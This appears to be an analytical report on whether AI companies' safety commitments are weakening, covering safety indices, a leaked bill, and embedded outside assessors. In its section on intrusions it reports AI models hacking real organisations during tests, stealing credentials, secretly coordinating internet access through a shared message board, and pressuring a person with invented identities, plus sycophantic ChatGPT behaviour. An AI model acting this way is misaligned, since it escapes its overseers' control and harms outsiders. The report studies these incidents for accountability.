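Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that a government could abuse the power to halt a model, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He said that the draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and liability to the states, and that Anthropic had taken the damage threshold from California law. That last defence is weaker than it sounds, because California uses the threshold to define the catastrophes that a developer must plan for. It is much easier to show that a model might one day contribute to a catastrophe than to prove that one is imminent.

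Anthropic gave up almost nothing by circulating the draft, and a firm driven by profit could easily have written it. Mowshowitz notes that the government had already improvised a way to block one Anthropic model, Fable 5. A high and predictable legal bar for blocking models would have protected the company from a repeat. Even the requirement for outside evaluators could appeal to a profit-driven firm that expected a stricter law otherwise.

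Anthropic wrote the draft for a few congressional offices and not for the public, so it is harder to dismiss as publicity than most items on either list. But it was also a starting point for negotiation. Cimino said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that didn't also limit regulation, so the text may show what Anthropic thought could pass rather than what it wanted.

Anthropic promised to revise the bill after the backlash (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If so, the draft reveals little about his priorities. It could still be a sign of drift, since a company can also start to give safety less weight when its leaders stop checking what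 their lobbyists propose.

Calvin's complaint about the letter to Congress raises a similar question. Anthropic wrote that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best explained by a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later corrected this. A misconfiguration can explain how Claude could reach other people's systems, but not why it attacked them. Anthropic had an interest in reassuring the people who might regulate it, so the error is more worrying than a similar one in a technical paper. The correction counts in its favour, and counts for more if Anthropic made it before anyone outside the company complained.

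### How both lists can be right

Calvin and Amodei could both be accurate about every item and still leave outsiders unsure what drives Anthropic. Suppose that safety and revenue conflicted in 60 of the decisions that Larkfield, the invented company, made last year. A critic could list nine in which Larkfield chose revenue, and its chief executive could list nine in which it chose safety, whether it had chosen safety 10 times or 50. Neither list would show the proportion, and because both cover a single year, they couldn't show whether the proportion had fallen. Detecting drift would require several years of such conflicts, selected by a rule that neither side could manipulate.

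A single strategy could also produce both lists. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, tries to infer Anthropic's strategy from its conduct. On this account, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause, use its lead to do safety research, and then let AI improve itself very rapidly. Such a company would sign huge computing deals and also accept large losses for safety, as long as those losses didn't make it fall behind.

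According to CA23, Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices, but its lead is likely to be worth less than a month when the time comes to pause. If this account is right, Anthropic hasn't yet made the decision that would show most about what drives it. A company driven by safety and one driven by profit would both race for the lead, so they would differ most clearly when they had to decide whether to give it up.

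### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published a much harsher verdict, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", and had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. It accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its safety reputation to attract investors, employees and the public. It also accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests.

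The Next Web's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) reports more specific charges from the Center for AI Safety, which says Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

Some of the charges are stronger than others. Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while trying to build it, but it defends this openly, and Amodei had explained his reasons at length a month earlier. Anthropic removed nuclear weapons from its safety framework without listing the change, so the word "quietly" fits that removal better than it fits the end of the pause commitment, which Anthropic explained in public. The leaked bill supports the charge of self-serving lobbying, but Anthropic's support for SB 53 suggests that self-interest doesn't fully explain its lobbying.

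The signatories include Nobel laureates, Fields medallists, people who want AI development stopped and people who want it to go as fast as possible. Their agreement is impressive but shows less than it seems to, because they may have signed for opposite reasons. A researcher who wants strict laws and an entrepreneur who wants none can both object to "self-serving regulation". Some signatories also have business interests in AI, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

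### Scoring the White House promises

A fixed set of questions can prevent people from choosing only the examples that suit them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, applied this idea to the 2023 White House commitments, which 16 companies eventually signed. They split the eight promises into 30 indicators, each quoted word for word from the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what the passage required, and 0 otherwise.

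Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using information available by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. That is a fair amount of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attribute much of it to the vague wording of the promises. For example, one promise is to "empower" trust and safety teams, with no explanation of what that requires.

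The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights against theft, with an average of 17 percent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but it could not exceed 21 percent, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds.) The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 percent.

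A low score doesn't necessarily mean a company broke its promise. Apart from one promise about public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence of what they were doing. If Larkfield had an excellent programme for catching disloyal employees but kept it secret, it would get the same zero as a company with no programme. Secrecy is especially understandable for security measures, but at least one company met each of the three indicators on protecting weights, so the others could probably disclose something without helping thieves.

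High scores can mislead too. The companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies that make neither received the full score. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

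The study shows more about what companies disclose than about their motives. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but the researchers note that the market clearly encourages this. They recommend that companies publish what they did to meet each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell what the companies would have done anyway.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute takes a broader view in its twice-yearly AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts graded each company in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades.

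Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers were harshest about plans for controlling extremely capable AI, where even Anthropic and OpenAI got only a D+.

The institute also found that the four companies with the highest grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Their high grades can still make sense, because an index that simply deducted points for broken or weakened promises would favour companies that had promised nothing.

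The grades depend heavily on who awards them. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give the evidence within a domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Suppose two reviewers agree that Larkfield deserves 3.0 for its tests and 1.0 for its security. If one gives the tests 80 percent of the weight and the other gives security 80 percent, their grades are 2.6 and 1.4. Replacing the first reviewer with the second would lower the average of seven reviewers' grades by 0.17, about half the distance between a C and a C+, even if Larkfield had changed nothing.

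Openness raises a company's grade directly, because ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, more than in any other domain. This emphasis is justified because outsiders can't verify the safety of a company that publishes nothing, and an index that ignored secrecy would reward it. But a company could be careful while publishing little, or could publish a full account of serious failures. The information sharing grade should therefore affect how much outsiders trust the other grades, as well as adding to the total.

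Companies can also adapt to the questions they are graded on. The Future of Life Institute lists changes that would improve each company's future score "with relatively modest effort". Some would require real concessions, such as removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the company's internal panel on dangerous models. Others would be easier to satisfy on paper. For example, Alibaba Cloud could publish a full safety framework and probably raise its grade before anyone knew whether its staff followed it.

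Finally, a company could rank first in every edition and still be nowhere near safe enough by the standard of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel. He wants companies to show that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million, as Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Russell compares this with the requirements for nuclear reactors.

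This also explains how the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, could sign the statement against Anthropic four months after the index ranked the company first. David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers, also signed. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, where Calvin works. These ties don't make their criticisms wrong, but they do mean that the index, the statement and Calvin's list aren't three independent assessments.

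### Does the index detect change?

An index could be good at ranking companies and still be poor at detecting drift, which requires comparing a company with its earlier self. The summer edition gives exact scores and also shows each company's letter grade from December 2025. If the letter boundaries stayed the same, it is possible to calculate how much each score could have changed:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Possible change in score |
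| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | −0.03 to +0.36 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | −0.28 to +0.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | +0.03 to +0.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | −0.41 to −0.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | −0.12 to +0.17 |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | −0.64 to −0.35 |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | −0.82 to −0.53 |

OpenAI's lower grade could reflect a fall of only 0.02, which would mean almost nothing. xAI's fall is large enough to take seriously, particularly since the institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. But DeepSeek's score fell by at least 0.53 even though it has never published a safety framework to drift from. The reviewers may have found new problems at DeepSeek, or they may have started to expect more from every company as models became more capable. Higher expectations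 could also explain part of xAI's fall.

Anthropic provides the best test, because it dropped its pause commitment between the two editions. The reviewers noticed, and the institute urged the company to reverse the decision. Yet Anthropic's overall grade stayed the same, and it kept the highest grade for safety frameworks. The reviewers may have reasonably decided that the new Risk Reports made up for the lost commitment, but someone who followed only the grades would have missed the most important change to any safety framework that year.

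A grade can also fall because harm has already happened. In the winter edition, scores for current harms dropped considerably, largely because ChatGPT had harmed users in several incidents. Including such harms gives a fuller picture of a company, but part of the index's total then reflects harm only after it occurs. Someone looking for early warnings would do better to follow the domains separately.

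The index is also slow. It appeared in July, about five months after Anthropic revised its framework, and its evidence ended before OpenAI's work on Astra, the dismissals of safety staff and the leaked bill. For later editions, its reviewers could also regrade a few companies on the old evidence. If those grades were lower than before, that would mean the reviewers' standards had risen, and they could subtract the difference from the apparent decline.

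Other monitors focus on companies' documents. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates safety frameworks against risk-management practices from older hazardous industries. Watchtower, a project of the Midas Project, tracks edits to AI companies' safety policies, including unannounced ones. Tracking edits compares each company with its own past, without waiting for a panel to meet. It could have caught the removal of nuclear weapons from Anthropic's framework, but not the gap in the company's classifiers.

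## Did warning signs come before harms that have already happened?

Past harms can show whether outsiders could have anticipated them, as long as the evidence is what the public knew at the time, not what investigators found later. A useful warning sign also has to point to a particular company, not the whole industry.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

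Insiders had a faint warning. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's launch tests measured. The tests it did run looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI launched. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the testers. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI research, was more sympathetic, pointing out that developers check hundreds of signals before a release and that models often feel odd for reasons nobody can identify.

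Outsiders had almost no evidence of the problem beforehand, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. The Financial Times had reported two weeks earlier that OpenAI was giving some testers days instead of months to test its models, and the company had just removed persuasion from its safety framework. Outsiders could have inferred from this that OpenAI was in a hurry, but not that ChatGPT would soon encourage people's worst impulses. Extra weeks would have helped little without a test for sycophancy, and the persuasion category wasn't about flattering individual users.

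### Grok's sexualised images

The public had a much clearer warning about xAI's chatbot, Grok. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok in large numbers to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January xAI limited the feature on X to paying users, and a few days later it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot and the British regulator had opened an investigation.

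The news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that X users were telling Grok to "remove her clothes" and that it responded with pictures of women in underwear or swimwear. In August xAI added a "spicy" setting to its image and video generator, and a reporter for The Verge found that the generator made topless videos of Taylor Swift even though the reporter hadn't asked for nudity. Consumer groups then asked regulators to investigate.

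Anyone who read those stories could have predicted more of the same, and worse if xAI made the feature easier to use. But this useful evidence was already a smaller version of the same harm. xAI's safety framework would have been little help because it mostly concerns weapons and loss of control. xAI had also released its Grok 4 model in July without a system card, and it received a D in the Future of Life Institute's December index. The missing system card suggested limited safety work, but neither sign pointed to this kind of abuse.

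It is also doubtful that xAI had drifted. The company had always advertised Grok as less restricted than its rivals, so the scandal is better evidence that its standards were low from the start than that they had fallen.

### AI models that broke into real companies

In 2026, models from four developers entered the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text.

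| Company | When the intrusions took place | When the company found out | When the public found out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | From January | 24 July; August for a fourth incident | 30 July; September for the fourth |
| Google | May | Late July | September |
| OpenAI | From 9 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Meta | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Early August |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in the most alarming incident, its Claude Mythos 5 model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, including one that belonged to a security company. The model then used that company's stolen credentials to get further into the company's systems.

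Anthropic's instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, also tested Meta's model. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), Irregular told reporters that Meta's incident was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Google's three intrusions also happened in Irregular's tests. The incidents at the three developers therefore can't count as three independent signs of carelessness, although each developer could have checked the connection itself.

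Even Anthropic's staff had little warning. In its September post *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Earlier system cards had described milder recklessness, such as a model searching for users' credentials, but a reader would have had to guess that the same tendency could lead to attacks on strangers.

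OpenAI's case was different because its models found their own way onto the internet. While working on ExploitGym, a very difficult hacking test, some of them looked for the answers on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that separate copies of a model had used an internal software library as a message board to share ways to reach the internet.

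OpenAI's staff saw parts of this weeks before the breach:

- In late May a team noticed a model using the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.
- On 4 July the models' activity crashed the library. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the models had a new board, and two days later they were sharing Hugging Face credentials.

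Outsiders knew none of this, but they had one relevant sign. In February OpenAI had admitted, in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, that its monitoring of internal use fell short. A reader at the time could reasonably have worried about what OpenAI's models were doing inside the company. In July its monitors of models' written reasoning weren't running on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. But the February admission was about staff using a coding model, not about tests, so better monitoring of that use might not have covered the tests.

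METR also gave a good public warning about the whole industry. On 19 May it published a study of the models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the study's conclusion that those models plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge. According to The Decoder, METR had also documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. The warning came more than seven weeks before the Hugging Face breach but months after Anthropic's first intrusion, and it gave outsiders no reason to expect the breach at OpenAI in particular.

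### Why honest companies looked worse

The four developers in the table are also the four with the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. These companies have very capable models, test them for hacking and, to varying degrees, report what goes wrong, so the overlap doesn't show that high grades predict intrusions.

Anthropic found its first three incidents only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search 141,006 test runs. The two victims it could contact hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic missed a fourth incident in that search and found it later while collecting records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and didn't find another as serious. A company that never searched could have truthfully reported that it knew of no intrusions.

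TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google learned of its incidents in late July but did not disclose them publicly until The Wall Street Journal reported them in September. The article also reports that Gemini stopped each time it identified the target as real, that it did no damage, and that the victims were told. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google didn't think the incidents required public disclosure. For about six weeks, a ranking based on publicly known intrusions would have shown Google as the safest of the four developers.

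Commercial pressure can't fully explain such incidents, because a government safety institute had one too. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Anthropic and OpenAI models taking harmful actions against real people during its tests. One agent invented online identities to pressure someone into approving malicious code. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

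### Three disasters with official inquiries

Evidence from older industries is better in one respect, because official investigators could obtain internal documents and establish who had known what.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that engineers had first seen damage to these seals in 1981. As the damage recurred, NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, accepted more and more of it. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers that the seal problem could lead to a catastrophe. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the cold, but the company's managers overruled them after NASA objected to the advice.

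The public could see only that NASA was trying to fly far more often and kept postponing launches. That was a reason to think the agency was overstretched, but the same had been true before most of the nine successful flights of 1985. The commission also found that NASA had cut its safety and quality staff. Outsiders could in principle have noticed the cuts, but wouldn't have learned about the seals from them.

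The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called what had happened the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from the design because earlier departures did no harm. She concluded that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and that each decision seemed reasonable in light of the previous one, contrary to the popular story that they knowingly broke the rules to meet a schedule. If she is right, an organisation can drift without anyone deciding to take safety less seriously, so its leaders' sincere denials are weak evidence against drift.

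BP's refinery in Texas City exploded in March 2005, killing 15 people and injuring 180, after workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken declining injury rates for proof that its refineries were safe. Those rates mostly measured accidents such as falls and cuts, which have little to do with whether a tower will overflow. Inside BP, audits and a staff survey had already revealed serious problems, and the company had cut costs despite the refinery's poor condition. The US Chemical Safety Board counted 23 deaths at the site in the 30 years before the explosion, including three in 2004, and outsiders knew about some of them.

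The industry then adopted better indicators. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard with four tiers. The top two count leaks and other releases by severity, the third counts near misses, such as a safety system being triggered, and the fourth covers routine discipline, including overdue inspections. Companies report the top two tiers publicly. The lower two give the earliest warning, but they are meant mainly for use inside each plant, so outsiders don't see most of the leading indicators.

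Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one faulty sensor gave it false readings. Investigators for a US House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator in 2012, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Boeing later persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

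Before the first 737 MAX crash, outsiders could have known that Boeing was competing hard with Airbus and that the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. A government inspector had criticised the FAA's supervision of such arrangements in 2015, but other companies had them too. Before the second crash, pilots and journalists knew about the flight-control software and what it had done in the first. The FAA had also privately estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Airlines kept flying the planes while Boeing worked on new software.

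### What a list of disasters leaves out

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers compared temperatures for only the earlier flights that had damaged O-rings. Damage had occurred on both cool and warm days, so they saw no clear pattern. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, added the flights without damage and found that damage was more common at lower temperatures. O-rings were damaged on 3 of the 20 flights (15 percent) at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or above, and on all 4 flights at 63 degrees or below.

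Leaving out uneventful cases hid a real pattern in the flights, but it can also create a false one when the cases are companies, because nearly every organisation has some record of haste, cost-cutting or ignored complaints. BP's five US refineries provide a rare comparison group. The Baker panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five, but only Texas City had a disaster on this scale. Someone who had seen those weaknesses in advance would have been right to worry about all five, but couldn't have known which would explode.

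Some AI cases also had obvious warning signs but no known harm. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later, a delay that critics called a broken promise. Nobody has traced any injury to the delay. That doesn't prove the delay was safe, but any count of how often warning signs precede harm has to include this case.

Deciding only after a harm how far back to look for warning signs causes a related problem. Over two years or more, almost any worrying event at an AI company will come before some harm. For example, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, and its models broke into Hugging Face 26 months later. A critic could call the first event a warning of the second, but this would be more convincing if someone could show that the team's unfinished work would have prevented the breach.

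The four developers whose models broke into other companies are also the four that the Future of Life Institute found had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. This match does not establish that weaker promises lead to intrusions. Three of the four used the same contractor, and a company that never promised to pause had no promise to weaken. Anthropic's first intrusion happened in January, a month before it dropped its promise.

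### How much could outsiders have predicted?

The clearest public sign in each case came at a very different distance from the harm, and the longest warnings were often the vaguest.

| Harm | Clearest public sign beforehand | Length of warning | Did it point to this harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophantic ChatGPT update | Report of shorter testing | Two weeks | No |
| Grok's sexualised images | Reports of similar images | Nearly eight months | Yes |
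| OpenAI's Hugging Face breach | Admission of weak internal monitoring | Five months | Partly |
| Anthropic's first intrusion | None specific | None | No |
| Challenger | More flights and frequent delays | At least a year | No |
| Texas City | Three deaths at the refinery | Six months to a year | Partly |
| First 737 MAX crash | Criticism of the FAA's supervision | Three years | No |
| Second 737 MAX crash | The first crash | Four months | Yes |

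Each of the two clear warnings was an earlier instance of the same harm. This supports watching for small failures and near misses, and checking whether the company fixes their causes. It gives much less support to predicting accidents from policy edits or resignations. Those signs may still show that a company is breaking its promises, but in these cases outsiders couldn't tell from them what would go wrong or when.

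The eight harms were chosen because they happened, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate for any sign. A fair test would have to start before the outcomes are known. Researchers could write down today which signs they consider serious, record which developers show them, and count the incidents at every developer over the next two years. The searches for incidents would also have to be equally thorough at every developer, or the test would again favour companies that don't look for them.

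### Drift or an honest mistake?

A harmful decision at a careful company can look much like one at a company that has drifted. When Anthropic developed Mythos 5, it trained one version with exercises meant to teach the model appropriate boundaries, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible, and one without. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now believes leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning (a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence), compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

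Choosing usability over alignment training is what one would expect from a company that had drifted, but a company that cared as much about safety as ever could have made the same choice. The exercises were new, Anthropic had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and the second version did only slightly worse in its safety tests, within the normal variation between training runs. Repeating the choice would be much harder to excuse now that Anthropic knows the effect.

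OpenAI's failure in July also has a plausible explanation other than drift. The leaders who handled the crash of the software library didn't know what another team had seen in May, and large organisations often lose information like this. But OpenAI had known since February that its internal monitoring was inadequate, and had interpreted its own framework in a way that let it postpone stronger safeguards. So the breach is some evidence of drift, but weaker evidence than if the people who restarted the tests had understood the danger.

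A company's response to the next warning can help separate the two explanations. In August OpenAI wrote that staff who receive its most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. David Robinson later described a training run that continued for two and a half hours after an alarm. If that alarm was one of the most severe and came after the 30-minute rule took effect, OpenAI again failed to act on a warning, this time despite having a written rule for how to respond.

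## What can be seen only from inside a company, and who is allowed to look?

Some of OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company could have seen them. Five kinds of fact would do most to separate drift from ordinary change, and companies publish little about any of them:

- Which unreleased models staff are using, what they let the models do and how closely they monitor them.
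- Which tests the company skipped or cut short, and who decided to do so.
- Which objections from safety staff managers overruled.
- How much computing power the safety teams got, compared with what they asked for.
- Which projects or customers got exceptions to the safety rules.

Most of these facts show whether the company chose safety when it conflicted with something else the company wanted. A single exception to a safety commitment is little evidence of drift, but a growing number, made for weaker and weaker reasons, would be hard to explain any other way.

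Outsiders occasionally learn by chance about something normally visible only inside a company. In April 2025, METR said it had been given little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied compromising safety. For more dependable access, outsiders need an invitation from the company or a legal right.

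### Assessors inside the building

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whose access inside a company is similar to an employee's. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about whether a company's monitors cover all its models or how its staff respond to an alarm.

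In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described its arrangement with METR, and a month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

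| Assessor | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
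| METR at OpenAI | Test versions and monitoring records from one very large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that only its staff use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

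Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators, which include the consultancy Accenture. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic can redact information including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

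OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and it expects to deepen these relationships.

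Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion is right so far, but the programme may be a cautious start, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. If access doesn't broaden, caution will be a much less convincing explanation for the current limits.

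Some of OpenAI's restrictions matter particularly for detecting drift. If an employee tells Apollo that a manager overruled an objection, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, since one employee's story may be wrong. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so frequent refusals would themselves be a warning. A right to delay publication is also useful because a company may need time to fix a security flaw before criminals read about it. But if the delay lasts until after a model's release, the report can no longer influence the decision to release it.

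OpenAI also chose narrow subjects. Its assessors will study whether models resist control, how they behave during training and whether the company's tests and monitors work. These questions are important but mostly about the models. None of the four announced assignments is to find out how often managers overrule safety staff or refuse them computing power, though drift is about such choices. Amodei's pledge, by contrast, explicitly covered adherence to safety commitments.

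Who chooses the evidence can matter more than how much of it an assessor reads. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company, made 400 safety decisions last year and that managers overruled a serious objection in 8 of them. An assessor who picked 40 decisions at random would have about a 57 percent chance of finding at least one of the 8, but if Larkfield picked the 40, it could leave out all 8.

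### What METR found and what Anthropic redacted

METR has already shown what an embedded assessor can do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, although they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

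METR's complaint that Anthropic's public August Risk Report understated the acceleration also depended on this access. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, which added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence was defensible, because Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and the company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it left out Anthropic's doubt about whether it had reached its own threshold, and nobody could have discovered that doubt from the public report.

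The public still had to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers speed up. Even a company that cared only about safety could reasonably do this, since it would not want to accelerate its rivals. But a company hiding bad news could give the same explanation, so METR's right to describe the redactions is very important.

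Confidentiality also protects against theft, because every assessor that holds a company's secrets is another target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key to public AI models, and in May someone tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a system that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information was obtained in either incident.

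### What the new laws require

Laws can apply even to companies that never voluntarily give outsiders access. Four sets of rules would each produce some evidence before harm occurs, though much of it would go to officials or auditors first.

| Rules | Timing | Most useful early evidence | Who sees it first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use | The state's emergency services office |
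| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025 | A risk report on each of the most capable models by the time it goes on sale | The EU's AI Office |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours | State officials |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | An annual independent audit | The auditor |

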